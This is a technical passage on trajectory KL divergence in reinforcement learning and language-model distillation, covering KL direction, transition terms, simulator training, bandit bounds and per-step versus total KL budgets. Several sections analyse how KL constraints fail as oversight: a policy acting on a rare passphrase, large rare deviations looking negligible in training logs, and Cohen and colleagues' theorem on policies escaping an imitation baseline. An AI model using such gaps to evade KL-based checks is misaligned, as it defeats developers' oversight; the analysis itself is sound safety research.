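A developer doesn't have to use one of the two trajectory KLs. They can compute the per-step KL in either direction at any prefix, whichever policy generated it, so there are four possible objectives, corresponding to the four combinations in the door table. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin et al., 2026) compares all four. In distillation, forward KL is KL(teacher‖student) and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher).

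They trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using teachers with 4 and 8 billion. Each run had 1,000 training steps, on answers of up to 128 tokens in one setting and up to 4,096 in the other. They then tested the students on four sets of mathematics problems and sampled several answers to each problem. Avg@k is the average accuracy over k answers. Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the k, so it rewards a student for trying different approaches. These are the results on MATH500 with the smaller teacher and k = 3:

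| Prefixes | Per-step KL | Avg@3, 128 tokens (%) | Avg@3, 4,096 tokens (%) | Pass@3, 4,096 tokens (%) | Average answer length after 4,096-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse | 42.65 | 47.37 | 60.04 | 8,189 |
| Student | Forward | 34.31 | 46.42 | 60.66 | 2,031 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 41.31 | 43.51 | 56.10 | 7,951 |
| Teacher | Forward | 37.72 | 42.09 | 57.08 | 6,257 |

Averaged over all teachers, test sets and lengths, reverse KL raised Avg@k by 2.45 points compared with forward KL, and student prefixes raised it by 1.80 points compared with teacher prefixes. The gain from reverse KL fell from 3.68 points in the 128-token setting to 1.21 in the 4,096-token setting, while the gain from student prefixes rose from almost nothing to 3.55 points.

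The state weights give a reason to expect the growing benefit of student prefixes. Two models that differ slightly at each token still produce similar prefixes after a few dozen tokens, so it hardly matters whose prefixes the average uses. After thousands of tokens, their texts have little in common, so the choice matters more.

Reverse KL made the students' outputs less diverse. In the 4,096-token setting, the entropy of their next-token distributions fell close to zero, and Pass@k was lower on average than with forward KL. Answers often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, as the table shows. The loss of diversity also hurt later training. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the student trained with reverse KL on its own prefixes fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. A blend of the two directions, weighted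 towards forward KL, kept most of the accuracy without the overlong answers.

Training on student prefixes also takes more computation. At 128 tokens, one update took about 3.6 times as much as an update on stored teacher answers with stored teacher probabilities. Most of the difference came from running the teacher over each new text rather than from generating the text. With the same total computation, training on the stored answers could therefore give better results.

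A later study gives less support to training on student prefixes. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the learning rate as well as the KL direction and the prefix source, using students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Across three tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic, the best Llama student trained on its own prefixes reached 72% accuracy, and the best one trained on teacher prefixes reached 73%. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on the learning rate and the prefix source.

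The two studies disagree less than it seems. In the three tasks Piskorz and colleagues used first, the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues also found no real benefit from student prefixes at that length. When Piskorz and colleagues moved to problems with answers of about 620 tokens, reverse KL on student prefixes performed best at the lower learning rate, though with only one run per configuration. Learning rates may also explain the disagreement over KL direction. Zhao and colleagues used a single rate, a twentieth of the lowest one in the later study, and reverse KL was the direction that proved sensitive to learning rate.

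Student prefixes did have one clear advantage at short lengths. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers and tested them on a harder version with four. Students trained on prefixes closer to their own did 10 to 15% better in both KL directions. The advantage didn't reliably persist after reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, the teacher was instructed to reason in Spanish. Students picked up the Spanish in nearly every configuration, but those trained with reverse KL on student prefixes still wrote mostly in English. The paper's suggested explanation is that the student's prefixes were in English, and a teacher continuing an English answer still gives English continuations a reasonable probability. The student therefore had little to correct in the states it reached. On teacher prefixes, which were in Spanish, even students trained with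 reverse KL learned to use Spanish.

### Several teachers

If a student can copy its single teacher perfectly, both trajectory KLs reach their minimum of zero when the two are identical, so the order of the arguments affects only the course of training. When several teachers disagree, the order also changes the optimal student. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) derives this optimum for a student that minimizes its weighted average divergence from all the teachers. Under forward KL, the student's probability for each complete answer is the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while under reverse KL it is their weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

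Suppose there are ten possible answers, and an expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, gives all ten the same probability. The forward-KL student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and the reverse-KL student gives it 0.98, so the reverse-KL student keeps more of the expert's knowledge. Di and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why on-policy distillation often causes less forgetting of earlier skills. The students' ranking flips if the expert gives the correct answer a probability below about 0.76.

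If the second teacher is wrong rather than uninformative, the forward-KL student still gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, because the average keeps the expert's weighted contribution. The reverse-KL student's geometric mean has no such lower bound, but the second teacher has to be extremely wrong to reduce the probability much. If the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability of one in 10²⁰ and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the reverse-KL student still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.38.

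The state weights directly cause a different problem for reverse KL when answers are long. An example in the paper has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and the correct first token is *a*. The expert, again with weight 0.9, chooses *a* first with probability 0.99. At every later step, it chooses *a* with probability 0.99 if the first token was *a*, and chooses at random if the first token was *b*. The other teacher always chooses at random.

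The forward-KL student starts with *a* 94% of the time, whatever the answer's length. For the reverse-KL student, the formula gives 98% for an answer of one token, 85% for 40 tokens and less than half from 68 tokens on, although the teachers' first-token probabilities stay the same. After *a*, the teachers' distributions differ at every step, and each further token adds at least 0.06 nats to the student's average divergence from them. After *b*, their distributions are identical, so the student can match both exactly. When the answer is long enough, the student therefore minimizes its total divergence by usually starting with *b*, the wrong token.

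When trajectory KL is averaged over the states a policy itself visits, the policy can lower it by acting more like the baseline or by steering towards states where the two already agree. A student trained with forward KL cannot lower its KL by steering, because the teachers' runs determine the states in its average.

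## When the transition terms cancel and when they do not

The transition terms in the trajectory KL cancel only if both policies face the same environment. Whether this condition holds depends on how the environment works, what the policies can see and remember, and what each trajectory includes.

### The exact conditions

Let hₜ be the record at step t, meaning every observation and action up to the moment when the policy chooses aₜ. The transition terms cancel if:

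1. the first observation has the same distribution under both policies;
2. given the same record and the same action, the next observation has the same distribution whichever policy is acting;
3. the record contains everything that either policy's actions depend on.

The probability of a run is then the product of the action probabilities π(aₜ | hₜ) and the response probabilities p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where oₜ₊₁ is the next observation. The response probabilities are the same for both policies, so the earlier proof works with hₜ in place of sₜ.

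The transition terms can cancel without the Markov property if they are conditioned on the full history instead of the current state. For example, the latest observation isn't enough to predict a lock that jams permanently after three wrong codes, but given all the earlier attempts, the lock behaves the same way for every policy. The chain rule in *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) likewise conditions each new reward on all the earlier ones. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) goes further and drops states altogether, treating a program's whole existence as one sequence of actions and observations.

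The transition terms also cancel when the environment has hidden parts, as long as neither policy sees them. For example, two card players with different strategies don't know the order of the remaining deck. After the same cards and plays, each unseen card has the same probability of coming next for both players, so the draw probabilities cancel.

### Memory and information left out of the record

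A policy with a private memory can break the complete-record condition. Suppose that for the ten button choices inside the door, π₀ presses with probability 0.5 each time, while π tosses a fair coin once at the start and presses all ten times if it lands heads and never if it lands tails. Before the coin is tossed, π also has a 0.5 probability of pressing at any given step. Comparing the policies step by step, without looking at earlier presses, would therefore give a KL of zero at every step and lead to the wrong conclusion that the policies are the same.

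But π produces only two sequences, each with probability 1/2, and π₀ produces each of them with probability 1/1,024. The trajectory KL is therefore ln 512 ≈ 6.24 nats. The decomposition gives the same answer if the action probabilities are conditional on earlier presses. The first step then contributes zero, because no earlier press has revealed the result of the coin flip, and each of the other nine steps contributes ln 2.

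We could also include the coin in the record and give π₀ a coin that it ignores. The per-step KL is then ln 2 at all ten steps, for a total of 6.93 nats. By the data-processing inequality, removing the coin from the record can't increase the divergence. Here it lowers the divergence by ln 2, which is the information about the coin that the presses provide under π but not under π₀.

Randomness is less of a problem when a policy uses it for only one action. The policies in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* produce each action by removing noise from a new random starting value in several steps. Leaving out the intermediate values lowers the divergence but doesn't make one action depend on the intermediate values of another. The method minimizes the divergence with the intermediate values included because it is easier to compute. According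 to the paper, an update can lower this upper bound without lowering the divergence between the trajectories of states and executed actions.

The transition terms may not cancel when the record omits information that affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin that has already landed. The gambler guesses at random under the baseline π₀, but looks at the coin first under π and always bets correctly. If the record includes the coin, the choice of bet contributes ln 2 to the KL divergence. If it includes only the bet and the result, the action term is zero because both policies bet on heads half the time. The whole ln 2 moves to the transition term, because bets always win under π and win half the time under π₀, even though the coin is fair under both. A difference in win rates that the recorded actions don't explain can therefore be a sign that one policy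 uses information missing from the record.

### When the dynamics differ

Let P be the trajectory distribution of π in an environment with starting distribution μ and transitions p, and let Q be that of π₀ in an environment with μ₀ and p₀. The chain rule gives

KL(P‖Q) = KL(μ‖μ₀) + E over runs from P of [ Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ)‖π₀(· | hₜ)) + Σₜ KL(p(· | hₜ, aₜ)‖p₀(· | hₜ, aₜ)) ].

The trajectory KL is the sum of the KL between the initial-state distributions, the expected action KL, and the expected transition KL. Both expectations are over trajectories of π in the first environment.

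Suppose the door in the example opens on 80% of tries in a simulator but only 10% in reality. For the door's response, KL(simulated ‖ real) is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.363 nats per try, and KL(real ‖ simulated) is about 1.146. Since π tries the door in half of its runs, the transition term is about 0.681 nats in the first order and 0.573 in the second.

| First system | Second system | Action terms (nats) | Transition term (nats) | Total (nats) |
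|---|---|---|---|---|
| π in the simulator | π₀ in the simulator | 8.646 | 0 | 8.646 |
| π in the simulator | π₀ in reality | 8.646 | 0.681 | 9.327 |
| π in reality | π₀ in the simulator | 2.493 | 0.573 | 3.066 |
| π in the simulator | π in reality | 0 | 0.681 | 0.681 |

The third total is much smaller than the second, mostly because π rarely gets inside the real door.

As with actions, the total is infinite if the first system can produce a transition that has zero probability in the second. If the simulated door always opens and the real one opens 80% of the time, the divergence of the simulated response from the real one is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats per try. The divergence of the real response from the simulated one is infinite, because the simulated door never stays shut.

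The trajectory KL divergence can also become infinite in continuous time. Linzner and Koeppl divide time into ever shorter steps and draw a new action at each one. If two policies differ by 0.1 nats per choice, the action terms add 1 nat per second at ten choices per second and 100 nats per second at a thousand, and they become infinite in the limit. The transition terms can stay finite, because a change of state becomes less likely in each step as the steps get shorter. Linzner and Koeppl therefore require the two processes they compare to have the same policy. The problem comes from redrawing the action at every instant, so it wouldn't arise for a policy that keeps each action for a fixed time.

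### Training in a simulator

Robots often practice in simulators because real mistakes are expensive. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use the leftover transition term to correct for the difference. They assume that the simulator and reality share the same states, actions, rewards and starting distribution, and differ only in their transitions. Their objective is the KL divergence of the policy's simulated runs from an ideal distribution that follows the real dynamics and favors high reward. After cancellation, each simulated transition has an extra reward of

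ln [ p_real(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a) ].

This correction is zero where the two environments have the same transition probabilities. For the door that opens on 80% of simulated tries and 10% of real ones, it is −2.08 after a success and +1.50 after a failure. Its average in the simulator is −1.36, the negative of the transition KL per try. Training with the correction gives a policy less incentive to rely on a door that seldom opens in reality.

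The method doesn't require either set of transition probabilities. It trains one classifier to predict whether a transition (s, a, s′) came from the simulator or from reality, and a second to predict this from s and a alone. The correction is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's. Subtracting the second removes any evidence that comes only from one data set having more examples of that state and action.

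Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal in reality, up to an entropy term in the reward, if the best real-world policy earns about the same reward in the simulator as in reality. They also assume that every transition possible in reality is possible in the simulator, since otherwise training might not cover behavior needed in reality. Their divergence needs the reverse condition to stay finite. Because the simulator comes first, the divergence is infinite if the policy uses a simulated transition that can't happen in reality, such as moving through a wall that the simulator lacks. This infinite penalty is useful because it rules out policies that exploit the missing wall. In practice, a trained classifier gives a large finite penalty instead.

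*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) argues that simulators rarely cover every real transition. A driving simulator may lack certain kinds of roads or weather, for example. The standard bound on how much a policy's reward can change between simulation and reality includes the average KL divergence of the real transitions from the simulated ones. If the policy encounters even one real transition that the simulator lacks, the bound becomes infinite and therefore useless. The paper's method gives more weight to simulated transitions that resemble real ones, and blends real and simulated transitions to fill part of the gap.

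### Environments that respond to the policy itself

Environments usually respond to actions, and this does not stop the transition terms from cancelling. A poker opponent who notices frequent bluffs and starts calling them is reacting to events in the record, and would react the same way to any other player after the same events.

The transition terms need not cancel if the opponent has studied the player's program before the match. The opponent's response then depends on the policy, including what it would do in hands that never come up, so the same record can lead to different responses for different players. In the door example, suppose a guard reads each program before it runs and lets the door open on 80% of tries for π₀ but only 10% for π, because π tends to press the button. The trajectory KL is then 3.066 nats, of which the per-step KLs account for 2.493 (third row of the table).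 Even two policies with identical action probabilities would have a positive trajectory KL if the guard treated them differently, for example because of their names.

Adding the name to the record doesn't help, because the first observation would then identify the policy with certainty and the divergence would be infinite. A longer record does solve the problem if the opponent knows the player only from earlier matches. We can then treat all the matches as a single run, so the opponent's knowledge comes from events in the record and the transition terms cancel again.

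A similar problem can arise in training if the environment contains a copy of the model. Suppose a language model can call a tool that passes questions to a copy of itself, and each update changes both. The tool's answers then depend on the policy, so their probabilities no longer cancel. One can fix this by counting the copy's tokens as actions too, with the copy's own prompt as their context. If the tool always runs a frozen earlier version, its answers are part of the environment and their probabilities cancel.

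### One policy in two environments

When the same policy acts in two environments, the action terms cancel and the transition terms remain, as in the last row of the table. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this case to train a policy whose trajectories are similar in both environments. Theorists mainly use this case to prove that some learning problems need a minimum amount of data, whatever the algorithm.

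The simplest such problems are bandits. A bandit is a set of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In each round, an algorithm pulls one arm and receives a reward. Run the same algorithm on two bandits, B and B′. At every round it has the same probabilities of choosing each arm given the same history, and *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) shows how these factors cancel in the log-ratio. The result is

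KL(runs on B‖runs on B′) = Σᵢ E over runs on B of [ Nᵢ ] × KL(reward of arm i in B‖reward of arm i in B′),

where Nᵢ is the number of times the algorithm pulls arm i. *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) restates this formula from a 2020 textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, and *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* traces this style of argument back to a 2002 paper by Auer and coauthors. The formula resembles the sum over states for two policies, with counts of pulls in place of counts of visits.

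Suppose both arms of B pay out with probability 0.5. In B′ the second arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the first is unchanged. An algorithm has to decide whether the second arm is better, and it must be right at least 95% of the time on either bandit. So it answers "better" with probability at most 0.05 on B and at least 0.95 on B′. By the data-processing inequality, its runs on the two bandits must differ by at least

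0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.65 nats.

Each pull of the second arm contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204 nats, and pulls of the first arm contribute nothing. The algorithm must therefore pull the second arm at least 130 times on average when the arms are equal. This holds for any rule for choosing arms, because the choices contribute nothing to the divergence. The proof of a similar bound in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the choice of arm to depend on all previous pulls and rewards.

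The same argument works for decision processes. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) considers one learning algorithm in two processes that differ only in their transition probabilities. The divergence is the sum, over states, actions and steps, of the expected number of visits times the transition KL. This holds even if the algorithm changes its policy as it learns, because the record covers all its runs. In *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), the algorithm also decides after each run whether to collect another. The terms for this decision and for any private randomness also cancel, because the algorithm follows the same rules in both processes.

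### Selecting whole runs

A trajectory distribution need not come from letting a policy act. One can also collect several runs and keep the best. Consider a fair lottery that a player wins with probability 0.5. If someone plays twice and keeps the better run, the kept run is a win with probability 0.75. Its KL divergence from a single play is

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.131 nats.

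The player's only action is to enter the lottery, which happens in every run, so the action term is zero and all 0.131 nats are in the transition term. No policy can reproduce the selected runs, because no policy can win a fair lottery 75% of the time.

Most selection favors both particular actions and lucky transitions. Suppose π₀ acts in the original door example and someone keeps only the runs that get inside. These are 0.8% of all runs, so their KL divergence from ordinary runs is ln(1/0.008) ≈ 4.83 nats. In every kept run π₀ tries the door, which it usually does with probability 0.01. This contributes ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats to the action term. The door also opens every time instead of 80% of the time, which contributes ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 nats to the transition term. A policy can reproduce the change in actions by always trying the door, but it will still get inside in only 80% of its runs.

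Similarly, when a developer samples two conversations between a model and users and trains the model on the better one, that conversation may be better because the model gave better replies or because the user was more helpful. Training can teach the model only to give better replies.

### Optimism in control as inference

Control as inference treats the search for a good policy as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts with the distribution of runs under random actions, multiplies each run's probability by e raised to its total reward, and rescales, which makes high-reward runs more common. This is a smooth version of keeping the best runs, and it likewise favors runs with good luck as well as runs with good actions. Levine shows that the reweighting changes the starting distribution and the transition probabilities,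 so these terms no longer cancel in the KL divergence.

Suppose a player chooses between a guaranteed reward of −5 and a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −20 with probability 0.9. The gamble's expected reward is −18. After reweighting, the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.1, and the guaranteed reward has a weight of e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067. About 94% of the reweighted runs therefore take the gamble, and almost all of those get 0. A player who copied these action probabilities would get −20 most of the time.

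The calculation assumes that the player can change the odds of the gamble by accepting a KL penalty. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to nearly 100% adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of transition KL, much less than the loss of 20 it avoids. This trade-off makes sense in the control problems of Kappen and colleagues, where the controller chooses the transitions, but a gambler can't change the odds.

Levine holds the starting distribution and the transitions at their true values and looks for the policy whose runs have the smallest KL divergence from the reweighted distribution. The transition terms cancel again, and the objective becomes the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy's actions. The gamble's value is now −18 rather than ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3, because the calculation averages the future rewards instead of taking the logarithm of the average of their exponentials. The resulting policy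 gambles about twice in a million runs.

When transitions are deterministic, each action has only one possible result, so reweighting cannot favor runs with lucky transitions, and a policy can reproduce the distribution of the reweighted runs exactly. This applies to a language model answering a prompt, because its transitions only append the tokens it has chosen. A policy could therefore learn to produce, in a single attempt, the same distribution of answers as sampling two answers to a prompt and keeping the better one.

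The starting distribution can still change. If a developer pools answers to many prompts and reweights them all together, easy prompts will become more common. No policy can reproduce this shift, because a policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Rescaling the probabilities separately for each prompt avoids the problem.

### Transcripts with text from users and tools

The transcript of a language model agent contains the model's messages and tool calls, users' replies, and the web pages, error messages or files that tools return. Only the model's tokens are actions, so only they enter the sum for trajectory KL. The rest belong to the transitions. Lang and colleagues, whose lemma sums over the model's turns in a dialogue, describe tool use in the same way. The action is a call to an outside program or a reply to the user, and the program's response helps to form the next state.

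The excluded tokens still matter because the model's later choices depend on them. To apply the rule, one runs both models over the whole transcript and then masks, or discards, the log-ratios at positions that the user or a tool filled.

Forgetting the mask is an easy mistake, because a language model assigns probabilities to every token in a transcript, including the user's. But π(user's token)/π₀(user's token) compares two predictions of what the user would write. The probability that the user wrote it is the same under both policies. The average of the extra log-ratio is

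KL(user‖π₀'s prediction) − KL(user‖π's prediction),

which can have either sign. Suppose a user answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If π predicts this correctly while π₀ gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, each answer adds 0.18 nats on average. If the two models' predictions are the other way round, each answer subtracts 0.18 nats. A model can then seem closer to the baseline just because it has become worse at predicting users.

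Tool output can make the error large. If a tool returns a page of 2,000 tokens and the average log-ratio on it is 0.01 nats, the page adds 20 nats to the estimate, even though neither model wrote the text. Using the full per-step KL at those positions prevents negative values, but it still counts differences in how the two models predict the tool's text.

The transcript must also be complete. Some systems delete a model's written reasoning before saving the conversation, but the saved answer still depends on that reasoning. Running the models on the saved text alone gives the probability of the answer without the reasoning, which can be very different from the probability the model used when it generated the answer.

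### The worst case over observations

Trajectory KL weights each observation by how likely the environment is to produce it, so two policies can have a tiny trajectory KL and still behave very differently after a rare observation. Suppose π always opens a safe when it sees a certain passphrase, π₀ does so with probability 0.001, and the policies are otherwise identical. The per-step KL after the passphrase is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. If the passphrase appears in one run in a million, the trajectory KL is about 0.000007 nats.

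Cohen and colleagues use a stricter measure in their theorem about baselines that imitate a trusted policy. In place of the average over observations it has a maximum:

max over observation sequences of { Σ over action sequences of [ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ln ( ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ) ] }

This is the expected evidence for π over π₀ from π's actions, with the observations chosen to make that evidence as strong as possible. For the safe, it is 6.9 nats no matter how rare the passphrase is. It doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so we can calculate it without knowing the environment. But ordinary runs may never include the observations that determine it.

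In the door example, the measure is 1.614 + 17.578 ≈ 19.19 nats, while the trajectory KL is 8.65 nats. Even a door that opened on every try would give only 10.40 nats. The measure is larger because its definition fixes the observations before summing over the actions, so the maximum includes a sequence in which the program is inside even after leaving the door alone.

Fixing the observations in advance can also make the measure too small. Suppose both policies choose A or B with equal probability and then observe x or y. Their next-action distributions have a KL divergence of 1 nat after A and x or after B and y, and are identical otherwise. Whichever observation we fix, the policies differ in only half the runs, so the measure is 0.5 nats. But if the environment always shows x after A and y after B, they differ in every run, and the trajectory KL is 1 nat. An upper bound that holds for every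 environment requires maximizing over each observation separately, given the actions that precede it.

When a language model answers a single prompt without users or tools, there are no outside observations to maximize over, so the measure equals the trajectory KL for that prompt.

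## Budgets that scale with the horizon

A KL budget can limit each step or the whole run, and the decomposition converts the first kind of limit into the second. If the per-step KL is at most ε in every state, each of the T terms in the sum is at most ε, so

trajectory KL(π‖π₀) ≤ T × ε.

The two sides are equal when π is at the cap in every state it visits. With a cap of 0.01 nats per token, a model can move 1 nat from its baseline over 100 tokens, 10 nats over 1,000 and 1,000 nats over 100,000. If a developer keeps the same cap while answers become a hundred times longer, the total limit becomes a hundred times looser.

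In the door example, the largest per-step KL is 1.758 nats, so the bound for 11 steps is 19.3 nats. The actual total is 8.65 nats because π spends more than half its steps outside, where the two policies agree.

The converse does not hold, since the trajectory KL can be small even when the KL at some step is large. As in the earlier example of the safe, a state that π reaches with probability p, at most once per run, adds only pk to the total if the per-step KL there is k. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that no function of trajectory KL can bound the largest per-step KL. If the per-step KL is 1 in that state and zero everywhere else, the total is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the largest per-step KL stays at 1.

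If the total KL over a trajectory is B nats, the per-step KL in state s is at most B/N(s), where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s. A limit on the total therefore constrains the per-step KL tightly in common states and hardly at all in rare ones.

### What a total allows

To see what a given number of nats means in practice, take any event that has probability q under π₀ and r under π. By the data-processing inequality,

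trajectory KL ≥ r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)].

Making the event certain (r = 1) therefore requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q). With a KL budget of B nats, a policy can make an event certain only if the baseline produces it with probability at least e^(−B). Ten nats is enough for an event that happens in about 1 of 22,000 baseline runs.

| Trajectory KL (nats) | Rarest baseline event that π can make certain | Rarest baseline event that π can make happen half the time |
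|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 29 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ |

The last column has much rarer events because trajectory KL is an average over runs. A policy that behaves normally half the time can use twice as many nats in the other half. (For the same reason, a small trajectory KL need not contain the damage from a reward function whose rare errors are enormous.)

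These are the smallest possible KL divergences. When the dynamics are deterministic, a policy can achieve them by matching the baseline's trajectory distribution conditioned on the event. With random dynamics, making the event certain may require a larger divergence or be impossible. For example, no policy can get inside on every run if the door opens on only 80% of tries.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn an answer with a 1-in-22,000 chance into the only answer the model gives. Spread over a 1,000-token answer, it averages 0.01 nats per token, which looks negligible in a training log.

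### Quantilizing steps and quantilizing plans

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, shows how much it matters whether a method is applied to each step or to the whole run. Cohen and colleagues describe it as closely related to KL penalties. A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the baseline's options instead of taking the one with the highest score. With q = 0.1, it keeps the best tenth of the baseline's probability and discards the rest, so no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the baseline is therefore at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

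Suppose a run has 100 steps. Quantilizing the action at every step allows 100 × 2.30 ≈ 230 nats in total, and a run can become up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. If the dynamics are deterministic, the policy can instead quantilize once, by sampling a complete plan from the baseline's best tenth of plans. This allows only 2.30 nats for the whole run. A disaster that occurs in one in a million baseline runs then occurs in at most one in 100,000, whereas quantilizing at every step puts no useful limit on its probability.

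With random dynamics, no policy could reproduce the best tenth of runs, because some of them did well by luck.

A step-by-step quantilizer stays within 2.30 nats over 100 steps only if q is at least 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 0.977, so it can discard no more than the worst 2.3% of the baseline's actions at each step.

The large ratio also makes step-by-step selection a more powerful search. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this using the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of an answer and the baseline's. This is roughly the number of baseline answers needed to see a good one by chance. For a simplified class of language models, the paper proves that any algorithm restricted to sampling needs more samples as this coefficient grows, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. Under further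 assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token depends only on the ratio for single tokens. If each token's ratio is 2, the ratio for a 100-token answer can be 2¹⁰⁰.

### How the best policy spends a total budget

A limit on the total leaves the policy free to decide where to deviate. To find the best choice, one can replace the limit with a penalty and maximize

expected total reward − β × trajectory KL(π‖π₀),

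where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. *ARES* (2025), a paper on controlling how long models reason, derives the penalty from the limit in this way. β is the Lagrange multiplier of the total budget, so it's zero if the limit makes no difference to the best policy. The method tracks the KL during training and adjusts β to keep the total near the budget.

By the chain rule, the penalty becomes a cost of β × per-step KL in each state, and dynamic programming can then solve the problem backwards from the last step. Let V(s) be the highest expected reward, minus penalties, that a policy can collect from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a plus the expected V of the next state. In state s, the policy should maximize

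Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − β ln( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) ].

The solution is

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp[ (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ], with V(s) = β ln Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp[ Q(s, a) / β ].

We can check this by solving the first formula for Q(s, a), which gives V(s) + β ln(π*/π₀), and substituting the result into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves V(s) − β KL(π(· | s)‖π*(· | s)). KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is V(s), and only π = π* reaches it.

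In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) build a training method for language models on this formula. They define Q from the model's own probabilities, so learning better estimates of Q also updates the policy. Their general theory includes a discount factor, but they set it to 1 for language models, so the per-token penalties sum to the penalty on the whole answer.

In a state where every action has the same Q, π* equals π₀ and the per-step KL is zero. π* deviates from π₀ only where the choice of action affects later reward, and it deviates more when the effect is larger.

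Suppose each button press in the door example earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. Inside, π* presses with probability 0.451, and V is 0.247 for each remaining step. Trying the door is therefore worth 0.8 × 2.47 ≈ 1.98, which raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.345. The trajectory KL is 2.07 nats, and no policy with the same total earns more. A developer could guarantee that total with a uniform cap of 2.07/11 ≈ 0.188 nats per step, but the best policy under the cap does much worse:

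| | Baseline | Best policy with a total of 2.07 nats | Best policy with a cap of 0.188 nats per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of trying the door | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.118 |
| Probability of a press inside | 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| Expected presses per run | 0.008 | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| Trajectory KL (nats) | 0 | 2.07 | 0.37 |

The best policy uses 0.95 nats at the door, about 0.41 at each step inside and none outside. The uniform cap prevents the large deviation at the door, where it's most valuable, and allots most of the budget to steps outside, where deviating doesn't increase reward.

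Developers don't always want concentrated deviation. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers language models that earn a reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own answers to the same question. A model can earn this reward by changing only the few tokens that state the answer. Changing the reasoning too would add a penalty at many more tokens, so the paper concludes that a per-token KL penalty favors changing only the answer. Its proof compares the two penalties without solving for the best policy, but the formula for π* supports the same conclusion when only the answer tokens affect the reward.

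The trajectory KL can vary even when β is fixed. The best policy's reward minus its KL penalty must be at least the baseline's reward, since the baseline has no penalty. Its trajectory KL is therefore at most its gain in reward over the baseline divided by β. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is at most 10 nats for any horizon. If every step offers a new reward, the possible gain grows with the horizon, and so does the bound.

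### A budget spent on silence

Cohen and colleagues asked in 2024 how much a total budget restrains a policy when the baseline has learned by imitation. In their theorem, the baseline is an ideal Bayesian predictor of a trusted human's actions. It considers every computable way the human might behave, and each extra bit in the shortest program for a behavior halves its starting weight. (The KL measure is the worst case over observations from the previous section.)

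The theorem applies after an unprecedented event, one that has never occurred in the predictor's history. From then on, some policy gets nearly the highest possible expected reward with a bounded KL divergence from the baseline. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and the target level of reward, but not on the length of the run or how cautious the human was.

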